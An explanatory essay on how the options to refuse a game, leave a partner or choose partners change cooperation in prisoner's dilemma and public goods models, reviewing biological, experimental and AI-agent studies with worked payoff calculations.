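# How refusing, leaving and choosing partners change cooperation among AI agents

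## Fixed pairing and the three choices it leaves out

When several artificial agents share an environment, they often face a social dilemma: each can gain by exploiting the others, although all would do better if all cooperated. Economists and biologists have long used small mathematical games to study such dilemmas among people, animals and firms, and AI researchers have borrowed those games to test whether their agents cooperate. In most of these tests the experimenter decides who plays with whom, a design called fixed pairing. This makes results easy to compare, but it removes three choices that people make every day: refusing a deal, leaving one that has gone wrong, and choosing whom to deal with. Restoring any of these choices changes which behaviour benefits an agent, and it can help cheats as well as cooperators.

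### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-player social dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry traces it to early 1950, when the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to explain the game to psychologists.

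In its simplest version, the donation game, a player either cooperates, which costs it c and gives the other player b, or defects, which costs nothing and gives nothing. The benefit is larger than the cost (b > c > 0). The payoffs to the player in the left-hand column are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c | −c |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

Defecting saves a player c whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 0, though each would have got b − c if both had cooperated. With b = 2 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 1. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gets 2.

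Much of the literature uses four letters instead: T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) gives both notations and the two conditions that make a game a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition means that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. The donation game is the special case T = b, R = b − c, P = 0, S = −c. Khodarinova and Webb use another common choice, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, for their calculations in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*.

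The public goods game is the usual counterpart for larger groups. Each of n players decides how much of its money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor larger than 1 but smaller than n, then divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. In a group of four with a factor of 2, a player gets back half of every unit it puts in, so it does better to keep its money. Yet if all four put in one unit, each gets two back. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on large language models, includes both a public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma.

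### Repetition, and a partner who cannot get away

Defection is less attractive when the same two players will probably meet again. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the current one. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), which is two if δ is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. Players can now base their moves on earlier rounds. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. This strategy became famous around 1980, when it won computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Grim trigger is a harsher strategy, in which a player cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects forever.

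Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates can expect

(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

A player who defects in the first round gets b at once and, at best, 0 in every later round, because the partner never cooperates again. Cooperating is at least as good when (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives b − c ≥ b − δb, which simplifies to

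δ ≥ c/b.

Delaying defection does not help, since the player faces the same comparison in a later round. For b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2. Defection is worth 2 whether δ is 0.9 or 0.3, but steady cooperation is worth 10 at 0.9 and about 1.4 at 0.3, so the pair cannot sustain cooperation at the lower value.

Tit-for-tat has the same threshold in the donation game, because defecting saves a player c now but loses them b in the next round, if there is one. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the two rules can have different thresholds. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger needs δ of at least 1/2 and tit-for-tat needs at least 2/3, because a player facing tit-for-tat can alternate between defecting and cooperating. Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however large δ is.

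The bound c/b also appears in evolving populations. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) examines a forgiving version of tit-for-tat that overlooks a defection with probability q. In a large population, this strategy can sustain cooperation if q < 1 − c/(δb). A positive q can meet that condition only if δ > c/b.

Agents that learn their strategies fit the theory less well. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that have earned the highest rewards. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), two such agents play the repeated donation game and remember only the previous round. When they rarely experiment, grim trigger is stable if the weight they put on future rewards exceeds c/b. Tit-for-tat is never stable. By the arithmetic above, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner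 lowers the agent's reward by c now and raises it by b next round, whatever happened in the previous round. The agent therefore has no reason to keep copying its partner, and drifts towards always cooperating or always defecting.

All these results depend on what happens after the first defection. In the grim-trigger calculation, the defector gets 0 in every round after the first because it still faces the player it cheated. Suppose instead that it can leave after each round and meet a stranger who opens by cooperating, and let δ now be the chance that the defector itself has another round to play. It then gets b every round, for an expected total of b/(1 − δ), which is more than the steady cooperator's (b − c)/(1 − δ) at every value of δ. With b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, a defector that keeps changing partners can expect a total of 20, a steady cooperator 10, and a defector that cannot leave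 its partner 2. Raising δ, the usual remedy, doesn't help here because it increases the first two totals in the same proportion.

Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, describe a spectrum from fixed pairing, where nobody can change partners, to free exit, where anyone can leave after any round. Tit-for-tat can be an equilibrium under fixed pairing but not under free exit, where cooperative equilibria need a trust-building phase of some opening rounds without cooperation. Free exit also helps honest players, because they can leave a partner who cheats.

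### Refusing, leaving and selecting

Refusal means declining an interaction before it starts and taking a payoff that does not depend on the other agent. Leaving means ending an interaction that has begun, usually to find another partner. Partner selection means picking a partner from several candidates, or being picked from among them.

Suppose a commuter's neighbour suggests that they take turns driving to work. The driver spends fuel and time and the passenger saves a fare, so each would rather ride than drive. The commuter can refuse and take the bus, which costs the same however reliable the neighbour would have been. The bus is her outside payoff, which is what she gets if she does not deal with the partner on offer. Or she can agree, find that the neighbour oversleeps whenever it is his turn, and leave after two weeks by asking the office to match her with somebody else. Her switching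 cost is the mornings without a lift while she waits, and the next driver may be worse. If four colleagues had offered to share a car from the start, she could have compared them and chosen the one she preferred, provided that colleague also wanted to share with her.

| | When | Who decides | What the agent gets instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | Before the first round | Either side alone | A payoff that does not depend on the partner (the bus) |
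| **Leaving** | After at least one round | Either side alone | Usually a new, often unknown partner, less the switching cost |
| **Partner selection** | Before the first round, among several candidates | The chooser, and the candidate too if it may decline | The next-best candidate |

Formal models combine these choices differently, so a result about "the option to leave" in one model may not hold in another. Khodarinova and Webb object that the standard repeated game is unrealistic because it forces individuals to take part. In their model, both players decide before each round whether to associate or break up. If either chooses to break up, both live alone from then on with a fixed payoff, so a cheat exploits one partner once. In the model of Graser and colleagues, players who leave enter a pool and draw a new partner at random, with no information about that partner's past, so a cheat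 can exploit someone new. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners*, by Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion, adds partner selection to Axelrod's tournament. Players offer games to a limited number of preferred partners, based on what past encounters lead them to expect, and can refuse offers they receive.

### Partner control and partner choice

Biologists found fixed pairing too limited when they tried to explain cooperation between unrelated animals. From the early 1980s, they mainly used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Noë (2016), in *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?*, groups such explanations under partner control, in which each individual tries to influence its partner's behaviour by defecting in return, harassing or punishing. Partner choice explanations start from the observation that an animal that abandons one partner will probably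 look for another.

For people, *To Punish or to Leave* describes the difference between punishing and leaving in terms of incentives. Punishing a partner puts the punisher at a disadvantage now and brings a benefit if the partner behaves better later, so the punisher has to stay to get that benefit. Someone who leaves does not need the old partner to improve. The two still overlap, because being deserted can discipline a partner much as retaliation does, as Hammerstein and Noë (2016) point out in *Biological trade and markets*. Control and choice models differ more clearly in what an individual compares. In a pure control model, it compares cooperating with this partner to not cooperating at all, and in a choice model it also compares this partner with the others it could have.

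In the early 1990s several biologists contrasted control models with a view of cooperation as a market. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, built on that work to spell out what the control models left out. They argued that researchers using the prisoner's dilemma kept asking how an individual can stop its partner from cheating, and took for granted that pairs form at random or through some outside mechanism. That assumption is reasonable for the owners of neighbouring territories, who cannot pick their neighbours, but plainly wrong for many other animals. Noë and Hammerstein also suspected that cheating is a minor problem in most cooperation in nature, though they conceded that this may be because cheating destroyed the cooperation in which it was a major problem.

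Assuming fixed pairs also affected which strategies looked good. Early models put agents into random, lasting pairs, and *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* notes that this setting favoured rules based on sanctions, such as tit-for-tat. An agent that can't leave its partner has few other ways to deter defection.

Researchers have found little field evidence for such rules. Hammerstein and Noë review the best-known cases (coalitions of male baboons, blood-sharing in vampire bats, grooming in vervet monkeys, egg-trading in fish) and report that later work cast doubt on each. Noë dates the first convincing animal example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma to 2008. Both men helped to found the rival theory of biological markets, in which organisms choose among competing trading partners, so their survey is not a neutral one. But their stake in that theory does not easily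 explain the lack of clear cases after decades of searching. They also draw a comparison with mating, pointing out that nobody would lock one peacock and one peahen in a pen to find out why males have such long trains.

An experiment with cleaner fish shows the kind of effect that a model of one isolated pair leaves out. These fish eat parasites off other fish, their clients. Some clients live within reach of only one cleaner, while others range past several and swim off if a cleaner keeps them waiting. In *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force*, Bshary and Grutter gave twelve cleaners two plates of food. They withdrew one plate if the cleaner did not feed there first, and left the other until the cleaner came to it. By the end of the first day, ten of the twelve cleaners usually began with the plate that would otherwise be withdrawn. The experimenters then swapped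 the roles of the plates, and by the end of the second day eleven did. Both plates held the same amount of food, so the cleaners went to one sooner because they would otherwise lose it. Bshary and Grutter acknowledge that a very simple feeding rule could produce this behaviour, but clients that can go elsewhere would still benefit from it.

Partner choice is limited because searching takes time and energy and can expose an animal to predators. If these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of a better partner, two animals are in effect stuck with each other, and Noë expects partner control to take over again. The relation between the two theories is unsettled, even among their founders. Hammerstein and Noë call market theory an extension of partner control models. On his web page *Biological Markets*, last updated in 2023, Noë denies that market theory is an extension of reciprocal altruism, the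 best-known partner control theory, but grants that control models describe relationships reasonably well where switching partners has large drawbacks.

### Why the question arises for artificial agents

Researchers have tested computer programs in social dilemmas since Axelrod's tournaments. They moved on to learning algorithms in the 1990s and to deep reinforcement learning from about 2017. Many recent tests use language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses the actions. In these tests, the actions are moves in a game or choices of partner.

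Some of these agents do have fixed partners. A company that builds a product out of five agents can decide which one hands work to which, and the agents have no say. Other systems leave that decision to the agents. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) describes designs in which one agent splits up a task and recruits others to help, and marketplaces that are beginning to let that agent choose among several candidates. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) lists social networks and consumer markets among the settings where agents meet. In these settings, an agent may know nothing about the one it is dealing with.

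Experiments have begun to let agents choose their partners. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that many earlier studies specify who can interact with whom. Its own simulation lets fifty agents, each with a persona and a memory, decide whether to communicate, with whom, and on which of three platforms. These agents have no tasks or goals, so the simulation can show which ties form but cannot test how well they last when agents can gain by cheating. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that language-model agents typically defect in the prisoner's dilemma. When pairs are fixed, the victim is whichever agent the experimenter assigned. In an open marketplace, that agent might have refused to play or left after the first round, and the defector might already have found a new partner.

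## Declining to play: what a safe outside payoff does

Game theorists call a game optional if players can refuse it and take an outside payoff instead. In the optional prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates, defects or abstains, and if either abstains, both get the same outside payoff, σ. *Cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game with probabilistic abstention* (Cardinot, Griffith and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard ordering, T > R > σ > P > S, so abstaining is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. If σ were instead below S, the game's lowest payoff, everyone should play, and if it were above T, the highest, nobody should.

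Abstaining protects a player from cheats. Whether it also leads other players to cooperate depends on how many can play at once and whether they will meet again.

### The voluntary public goods game

In 2002 Christoph Hauert, Silvia De Monte, Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund published the best-known optional game, a public goods game that players can decline to join. N players are drawn at random from a large population. Cooperators join and contribute 1, defectors join and contribute nothing, and abstainers stay out and take the outside payoff σ. If S players join and n of them cooperate, each defector gets rn/S, where r is the multiplier, and each cooperator gets rn/S − 1. A player who is the only one willing to join also gets σ. The outside payoff is higher than the 0 each player earns in a group of only defectors, but lower than the r − 1 each earns in a group of only cooperators. Players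 have no memory, cannot tell who defected and cannot choose their partners, so they cannot retaliate or build a reputation.

With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, each player gets 2 if all five cooperate. A player who switches to defecting gets 3 × 4/5 = 2.4 and leaves the other four with 1.4 each, so defectors spread. Once everyone defects, they all get 0, which is less than the 1 an abstainer gets. Abstainers then spread, and most of the groups that still form are small.

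Small groups change the incentive to defect. A player who contributes 1 to a group of S gets r/S of it back, whatever the others do. Defecting therefore gains her 1 − r/S, which for r = 3 gives:

| Players in the group | Gain from defecting instead of cooperating |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.50 |

In a group of two, the player does better by cooperating. *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, a page on Hauert's simulation website EvoLudo, attributes the return of cooperation to the typical group becoming smaller than the multiplier, which temporarily removes the dilemma.

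Cooperators can earn more than defectors on average, even though a defector always earns exactly 1 more than a cooperator in the same group. A cooperator's groups are better on average because her own contribution is always in the pot she draws from. With r = 3, two cooperators who meet get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and in a mixed pair the cooperator gets 0.5 and the defector 1.5. If half the players cooperate and pairs form at random, cooperators average 1.25 and defectors 0.75.

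Cooperating starts to earn more than defecting well before everyone has dropped out. Suppose half the population abstains. For a player who joins, the chances that one, two, three or four of the other four candidates also join are 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Weighting the gains from defecting in the table by these chances gives −0.125 + 0 + 0.0625 + 0.025 = −0.0375, so defecting earns slightly less than cooperating. The two earn the same when about 46% of the population abstains. As cooperators multiply, joining becomes more attractive than taking the safe payoff σ, groups grow, and defecting again earns more than cooperating. According to EvoLudo, Semmann and colleagues confirmed these oscillations in an experiment in 2003.

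The cycle keeps cooperation from disappearing but does little for average earnings. When players copy higher earners in proportion to the difference in earnings, the population cycles indefinitely, and each of the three strategies averages exactly σ over a full cycle. In the long run, players do no better than if they had never been offered the game. If they instead switch to whatever strategy is currently best, the swings die down and the three types settle into a stable mix. The mechanism also needs a multiplier above 2, because the smallest group that can play has two members. With a lower multiplier, defecting earns more than contributing in every group, and a very large population ends up abstaining apart from brief bursts of cooperation. The model also assumes that two contributors get the same return on each unit as five would, which is not true of a task that needs five contributors.

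Placing the players on a grid, where each deals only with its neighbours, helps cooperators further because they can cluster. With a safe payoff of σ = 1, cooperators survive at any multiplier above 2 if players can abstain, but need a multiplier of about 3.9 if everyone has to play. When the multiplier is just above 2, however, the average payoff falls below σ, so the population would be better off without the game.

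### Two players

The shrinking-group mechanism can't work in the optional prisoner's dilemma, because two players either play or don't, and defecting gives the higher payoff whenever they play. Cardinot and colleagues note that abstention usually takes over in a population that mixes freely.

A grid does not always help either. Cardinot, O'Riordan and Griffith (2017), in *The Impact of Coevolution and Abstention on the Emergence of Cooperation*, simulated about 10,000 agents who each played with eight neighbours, with a temptation of 1.9, a reward of 1 and an outside payoff of 0.6. Defectors took over when agents had to play, and abstainers took over when agents could decline. A population of abstainers earns more than a population of defectors, but neither contains any cooperation. Cooperators did well only when agents could also weight some neighbours more heavily than others.

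In a 2018 study by Cardinot, Griffith and colleagues, each agent had a probability of abstaining, so it could play with some neighbours and not others. Agents copied this probability along with the strategy. This produced more cooperation than either compulsory play or a population split between agents who always play and agents who never do. Before cooperators form clusters, those who sometimes abstain lose less to defectors. Later, abstaining keeps them from taking over, and cooperators and defectors usually coexist.

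### Sitting out a round and coming back

Abstaining has a much stronger effect when the same players meet again. Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, simulated groups of three who play a repeated public goods game and can sit out any round. Each player follows a rule that sets their next move based on how many members cooperated, defected and abstained in the previous round. There are ten possible combinations and three possible moves after each, which gives 3^10, or 59,049, deterministic rules. Players copy the rules of others who earn more, and occasionally try a new rule at random.

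In the repeated game, cooperation rose to about 94% in a population that began with everyone always defecting. In the one-shot version, it stayed below 40% for every multiplier and outside payoff that Chen and colleagues tried. Shrinking groups cannot explain the rise in the repeated game, because Chen and colleagues kept the multiplier below 2 there so that defecting would earn more than cooperating within a round, even in groups of two or three.

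The explanation lies in how long players can punish a defector. The most successful rule is to cooperate after everyone has cooperated, defect after one member has defected, abstain after everyone has defected, and cooperate again after everyone has abstained. If the contribution is 1 and the multiplier is 1.4, full cooperation gives each player 0.4 a round. A player who defects once gets 1.4 × 2/3, or about 0.93. In the next round everyone defects and she gets 0, in the third everyone abstains and she gets σ, and then cooperation resumes. She would have got 1.2 over the same three rounds by cooperating. Defecting therefore gains her nothing if 0.93 + σ is at most 1.2, which requires σ to be at most about 0.27.

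If nobody can abstain, the best-known comparable rule punishes for one round only. Players defect together once and then return to cooperation. The defector's 0.93 then compares with two rounds of cooperation, worth 0.8, and cheating pays. Sitting out supplies the missing round of punishment. For a group of n players who each contribute c, the condition is

σ ≤ (2 + 1/n)rc − 3c.

A small outside payoff σ is enough for this purpose, but a large one does harm because it softens the punishment and tempts players to abstain permanently. The rule above and two close relatives make up less than 1% of all possible rules, yet the whole population used one of the three more than 96% of the time. When Chen and colleagues deleted these three rules from the simulation, cooperation fell to 71.5%. When they also deleted the rules that differed from these in a single response, it fell to 40.2%.

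The near-full cooperation requires a multiplier of at least 1.4, players who quickly copy whoever earns more, and wrong moves in no more than about 1% of cases. In the main model, new rules appear rarely, the game goes on forever, and later rounds count as much as early ones. Chen and colleagues report that abstaining still helps under a range of discount rates. Cooperation also stayed high when up to 90% of attempts to abstain failed. More restrictively, the model assumes that a player who sits out returns to the same group, so she cannot use the option to look for strangers to cheat, as she could if she were able to leave.

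### Who chooses to play

People may also differ in how willing they are to play. In *Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, Orbell and Dawes (1993) compared participants who had to play prisoner's dilemmas with others who could decline. Participants earned more overall when they could decline, and those who intended to cooperate did better relative to those who intended to defect. This was because intending cooperators were more willing to play, not because they were good at recognising and avoiding defectors.

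*Trust, Social Categories, and Individuals* (Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea, 1994) describes experiments of this kind in detail, though its subject is whether people trust women more than men. Six people sat around a room and, without talking, each made one decision about each other person. They had first earned $20 by filling in a long questionnaire, and could now double it or lose it all. Two cooperators gained $2 each. Someone who cheated a cooperator gained $3 to $5, and the cooperator lost $2 to $7. Two defectors lost $1 to $5 each. In eighteen groups, everybody had to play. In another eighteen, either person in a pair could opt out, and then neither gained or lost anything.

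Participants who could opt out chose to play about two-thirds of the time. When they played, they cooperated 52% to 59% of the time, depending on the sex of the two people, compared with 42% to 52% in the compulsory version. But they declined so many games that, by a rough calculation from these averages, only about 36% of all decisions were cooperative, compared with 45% when everyone had to play. Counting only completed games would hide this drop.

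It is not obvious why cooperators would be more willing to play than defectors. Orbell and colleagues give an example in which each player gains 2 from mutual cooperation and loses 1 from mutual defection, while a player who cheats a cooperator gains 6 and the cooperator loses 4. Someone who thinks the other player has a 60% chance of cooperating expects to lose 0.4 by cooperating but gain 3.2 by defecting. Someone who intends to cooperate should therefore play only if they think that chance is above two-thirds, while someone who intends to defect needs it to be above only one in seven. If everyone held the same beliefs, the option to decline would mostly keep cooperators out. *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* (1984) had made a similar prediction about people leaving groups, but its experiments did not support it.

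But people differ in how likely they think a partner is to cooperate. In *A "Cognitive Miser" Theory of Cooperators' Advantage* (1991), Orbell and Dawes proposed that players guess what a partner will do from what they intend to do themselves. Suppose that people who plan to cooperate put the chance of meeting a cooperator at 80%, and people who plan to defect put it at 10%. In the example above, only the first group would play. Cooperators would then meet each other more often than they would by chance, even though nobody can tell who they are. The effect depends on the payoffs, because a defector with enough to gain will play even if she thinks her partner will probably defect.

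*Entry or Exit?* (Nosenzo and Tufano, 2015) tested this explanation and found no such benefit. In its two-person public goods game, both players earned 80 points if they contributed everything and 60 if they contributed nothing. Some participants could take 61 points instead of playing. This option did not raise contributions, although an option to withdraw after seeing the other player's contribution did. Participants projected their own attitudes onto others, as Orbell and Dawes had supposed, but that had no visible effect on who chose to play.

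Nosenzo and Tufano point out that their design and that of Orbell and colleagues differ in too many ways to say which difference matters. One difference that may matter is the size of the outside payoff. In Nosenzo and Tufano's game, a player who contributes nothing gets 100 points if the other player contributes everything and 60 if the other contributes nothing. Staying out pays 61, so she does better on average by playing if she has more than a 2.5% chance of meeting a full contributor. An outside payoff this close to the payoff for mutual defection gives defectors almost no reason to stay out. In the games of Orbell and colleagues, the chance needed to make playing worthwhile for a defector was between 20% and 50%.

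People also don't reliably turn down partners who intend to defect. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, a later working paper, reports that participants more often rejected partners who intended to cooperate than partners who intended to defect, which surprised the researchers.

### Promising to cooperate, then abstaining

If declining is safe, people might be readier to promise cooperation. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, modelled this in two stages. Two players first decide whether to accept a joint commitment, which takes effect only if both accept and then slightly reduces each player's payoff. They next play a single optional prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Song and Han call abstaining "exit", but it happens before either player has made a move.

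Players accepted the commitment slightly more often when they could abstain than when they had to play. But cooperation fell almost to zero as soon as the commitment had any cost, and abstaining became common, especially when its payoff was high. The commitment doesn't change the game's payoffs, so a player who has made it still gains by defecting and can still avoid the risk by abstaining.

Song and Han then added a reward for players who keep the commitment. Under a strict rule, only those who cooperate receive it. A reward of about 0.75 was enough for cooperation to take over, less than the 1 needed to cancel the whole gain from defecting. Under a flexible rule, anyone who does not defect qualifies, including those who promise and then abstain. Since both earn the same reward, it gives players no reason to prefer cooperating to abstaining. Raising the outside payoff made cooperators less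 common under the flexible rule but not under the strict one. Yet the flexible rule can produce higher total earnings, even with less cooperation, when abstaining pays well and the reward budget is limited.

### Abstainers who affect the rest

An abstainer in the voluntary public goods game receives the safe payoff σ and neither adds to the pot nor takes from it. Real non-participants, however, often affect the people who take part. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, give the example of a patient who pays for private treatment and so leaves a public hospital less crowded. An expert who leaves a knowledge-sharing group makes it worse for those who remain.

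In their model, each abstainer either adds a fixed amount to the pot or removes a fixed amount from it. A fourth type of player, the punisher, contributes like a cooperator and also pays to fine defectors. Earlier work had shown that voluntary participation helps punishers establish themselves, because abstainers displace defectors, which allows players who contribute to spread. With an outside payoff of 1 and abstainers who leave the pot unchanged, punishers dominate if the multiplier is at least 2. When each abstainer adds 1 to the pot, a multiplier of about 1.4 is enough, and when each removes 1, it has to exceed 3.

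Helpful abstainers are not always good for cooperation, though. With a multiplier of 3, the model spends most of its time in these states:

| Outside payoff | Each abstainer adds 1 | No side effect | Each abstainer removes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Punishers (88%) | Punishers (86%) | Abstainers (85%) |
| **0.5** | Defectors (100%) | Punishers (86%) | Punishers |

At the lower outside payoff, help from abstainers supports the defectors. In a group of five with two abstainers and three defectors, nobody contributes, but the abstainers' help gives each defector 2/3, more than the 0.5 a player gets by staying out. Abstainers can therefore no longer displace defectors, so the cycle stops and everyone ends up defecting.

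## Leaving a partner: why it both protects and exposes cooperators

Leaving helps victims, who lose one round instead of many to a cheat. It also helps cheats, who can leave before the victim retaliates and start again with an unsuspecting partner.

Gibbons (2016) describes a 1993 model of mobile animals by Enquist and Leimar, in which free riders could exploit one cluster of cooperators after another without repercussion. Mobility therefore looked at first like an obstacle to cooperation. Later models also let the cooperators move, and their results were more favourable to mobility.

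### Why immediate cooperation cannot last

Suppose that leaving is free, that new partners are available at once and know nothing about each other, and that everyone cooperates in the first round with each new partner. A player who instead defects and leaves every round, a strategy called defect-and-leave, gets b each time. The others average at most b − c, because a pair can't earn more than 2(b − c) in a round. They would do better by switching to defect-and-leave, so the population is not in equilibrium.

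A player who defects in the first round and then leaves is unaffected by what the cooperators planned to do from the second round on, whether that was to retaliate, defect forever or leave. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved the result for prisoner's dilemmas more generally. In any equilibrium of their model, at least some players defect when they meet a new partner.

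Leaving exposes cooperators when a cheat can move on to new partners who don't know it cheated. In the model of Khodarinova and Webb, players who separate stay alone and get a fixed payoff z each round. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cheat gets 5 once and z from then on, while an honest player gets 3 a round. If β is the chance of surviving to another round, a player gains nothing by cheating as long as z is at most (5β − 2)/β, which is about 2.8 when β is 0.9. Players can then cooperate from the first round.

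### The trust-building phase

Where strangers are plentiful, cooperation can survive only if players lose something by starting again with a new partner. One way to ensure this is a trust-building phase, in which new partners both defect for k rounds. They then cooperate for as long as they stay together, and each leaves if the other departs from this pattern. Graser and colleagues concede that the name is a little odd, since defecting does little to build trust. The idea is that partners build it by staying together in anticipation of cooperating later.

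To find how long the trust-building phase must be, let δ be the probability that outside events leave a pair together for another round. Anyone whose pair breaks up finds a new partner and starts the phase again. An honest pair lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and a fraction δᵏ of those rounds come after the k-round phase. Each player therefore averages δᵏ(b − c) a round.

A cheat plays along for k rounds, defects in the next one and leaves. She reaches that round with probability δᵏ and then gets b. Her partnerships last 1 + δ + … + δᵏ rounds on average, so she averages δᵏb/(1 + δ + … + δᵏ) a round. Honest play is at least as good when

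1 + δ + … + δᵏ ≥ b/(b − c).

This condition is equivalent to (b − c)(δ + … + δᵏ) ≥ c. The right-hand side is what a player saves by defecting once. The left-hand side is the net benefit of cooperation she misses during another k opening rounds, weighting each round by the chance that her old pair would have lasted that long.

Graser and colleagues set c = 1 and give the condition as b ≥ (1 − δᵏ⁺¹)/(δ − δᵏ⁺¹), which is the same inequality rearranged. They also check the other ways a player could deviate. A player who leaves during the opening phase just has to start it again. Cooperating too early benefits only the partner and ends the partnership. Cheating in a later round leads to the same comparison as cheating at the first opportunity.

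With b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, the sum has to reach 2. One opening round gives only 1.8, so a cheat still does better, averaging 0.89 a round against an honest player's 0.80. Two opening rounds give 2.44, which makes defect-and-leave unprofitable because a cheat then averages 0.52 and an honest player 0.64. But everyone now earns 0.64 a round instead of the 1 they would get by cooperating immediately.

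The loss is greater when partnerships are short. For b = 2 and c = 1:

| Chance that a pair stays together (δ) | Shortest sufficient phase | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| **0.51** | 5 rounds | 0.03 |
| **0.6** | 3 rounds | 0.22 |
| **0.8** | 2 rounds | 0.64 |
| **0.95** | 2 rounds | 0.90 |

An opening phase can be made long enough to sustain cooperation whenever δ is above c/b, which is 0.5 here. Grim trigger requires almost the same δ under fixed pairing, but a grim-trigger pair earns the full payoff of 1 in every round. Free exit therefore leaves cooperation possible over nearly the same range of δ, but with some lost payoff, which is very large near the bottom of the range. A larger benefit reduces this loss. With b = 3, a single opening round is enough for any δ of at least 0.5.

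Opening defection is not only a theorist's construction, since Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, can discover it too.

### Less wasteful deterrents

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara derive how much cooperation a population has to give up. A player in a cooperating pair keeps cooperating only if starting over with someone new is sufficiently worse than staying. In the donation game, average earnings therefore can't exceed b − c/δ, or 0.75 in the example above. One opening round leaves the average at 0.80, which is too high. Two rounds lower it to 0.64, which is further than necessary, because the opening phase has to last a whole number of rounds.

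Populations that mix two rules can get closer to the limit. Suppose some players cooperate immediately and others defect for one round first. When the two kinds meet, the initial defector exploits the immediate cooperator and the pair splits up. Two players of the same kind stay together. A player who has found a partner of her own kind has a reason to keep that partner, since the next one may be of the other kind. Without this risk, it would take a longer opening phase to give her the same reason to stay.

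In one numerical example, mutual cooperation pays 55, cheating a cooperator pays 60, mutual defection pays 0 and a cheated cooperator loses 1. Each player has a 95% chance of surviving a round. If everyone defects in the first round with each new partner and cooperates afterwards, players average about 49.6. In the stable mixture, nearly nine in ten players looking for a partner are ready to cooperate immediately, and the average rises to about 54.4, just below the limit of 54.5. So a population with some exploiters can earn more than one whose members all follow the same cautious rule. But such mixtures exist only for some combinations of payoffs and survival rates.

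Difficulty in finding a new partner can have the same deterrent effect. Economists argue that unemployment discourages shirking because a worker who loses a job may not find another straight away. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that players can cooperate from the first round if the chance of remaining unmatched is large enough. But honest players also have to search when they lose a partner through no fault of their own.

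A little information can also shorten the opening phase, in which partners build trust. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* models players who can give a partner a letter once the two have begun to cooperate. Nobody can verify what the letter says, but its existence is enough to shorten this phase, because a player who always cheats at the first opportunity would struggle to get one.

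### Leaving defectors to one another

Trust-building rules deter cheats by making a fresh start unattractive. Out-for-Tat is simpler and mainly protects the victim. Its followers always cooperate, stay with partners who cooperate and leave those who defect. Several researchers arrived at this rule or a close variant under different names, including Schuessler in 1989 and Hayashi, who called it Out-for-Tat, in 1993. A population of only Out-for-Tat players can't be in equilibrium, because they all cooperate in the first round, but they can be the majority in a population that also contains defectors.

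Athena Aktipis introduced a version called Walk Away in 2004, for a prisoner's dilemma in which players move around in space. Two cooperators who meet stay together, but a pair containing an exploiter breaks up. Exploiters therefore spend more time alone and can end up earning less than cooperators. Mobility can help cooperators in her model, contrary to the earlier view that it helps free riders, because players move depending on how their partner behaved. Walking away is less attractive when other players are scarce, because finding a new partner takes longer, or when partners sometimes defect by mistake.

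In *Leave and let leave*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014) tested whether leaving could support cooperation by itself. They call the option to leave in response to a partner's behaviour conditional dissociation. Their more complicated 2010 model also let players change how they treated a partner they stayed with, which made it harder to isolate the effect of leaving. In the 2014 model, each player either always cooperates or always defects, and has a fixed rule for whether to stay or leave after a partner cooperates and another for after a partner defects. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies, none of which can retaliate by defecting.

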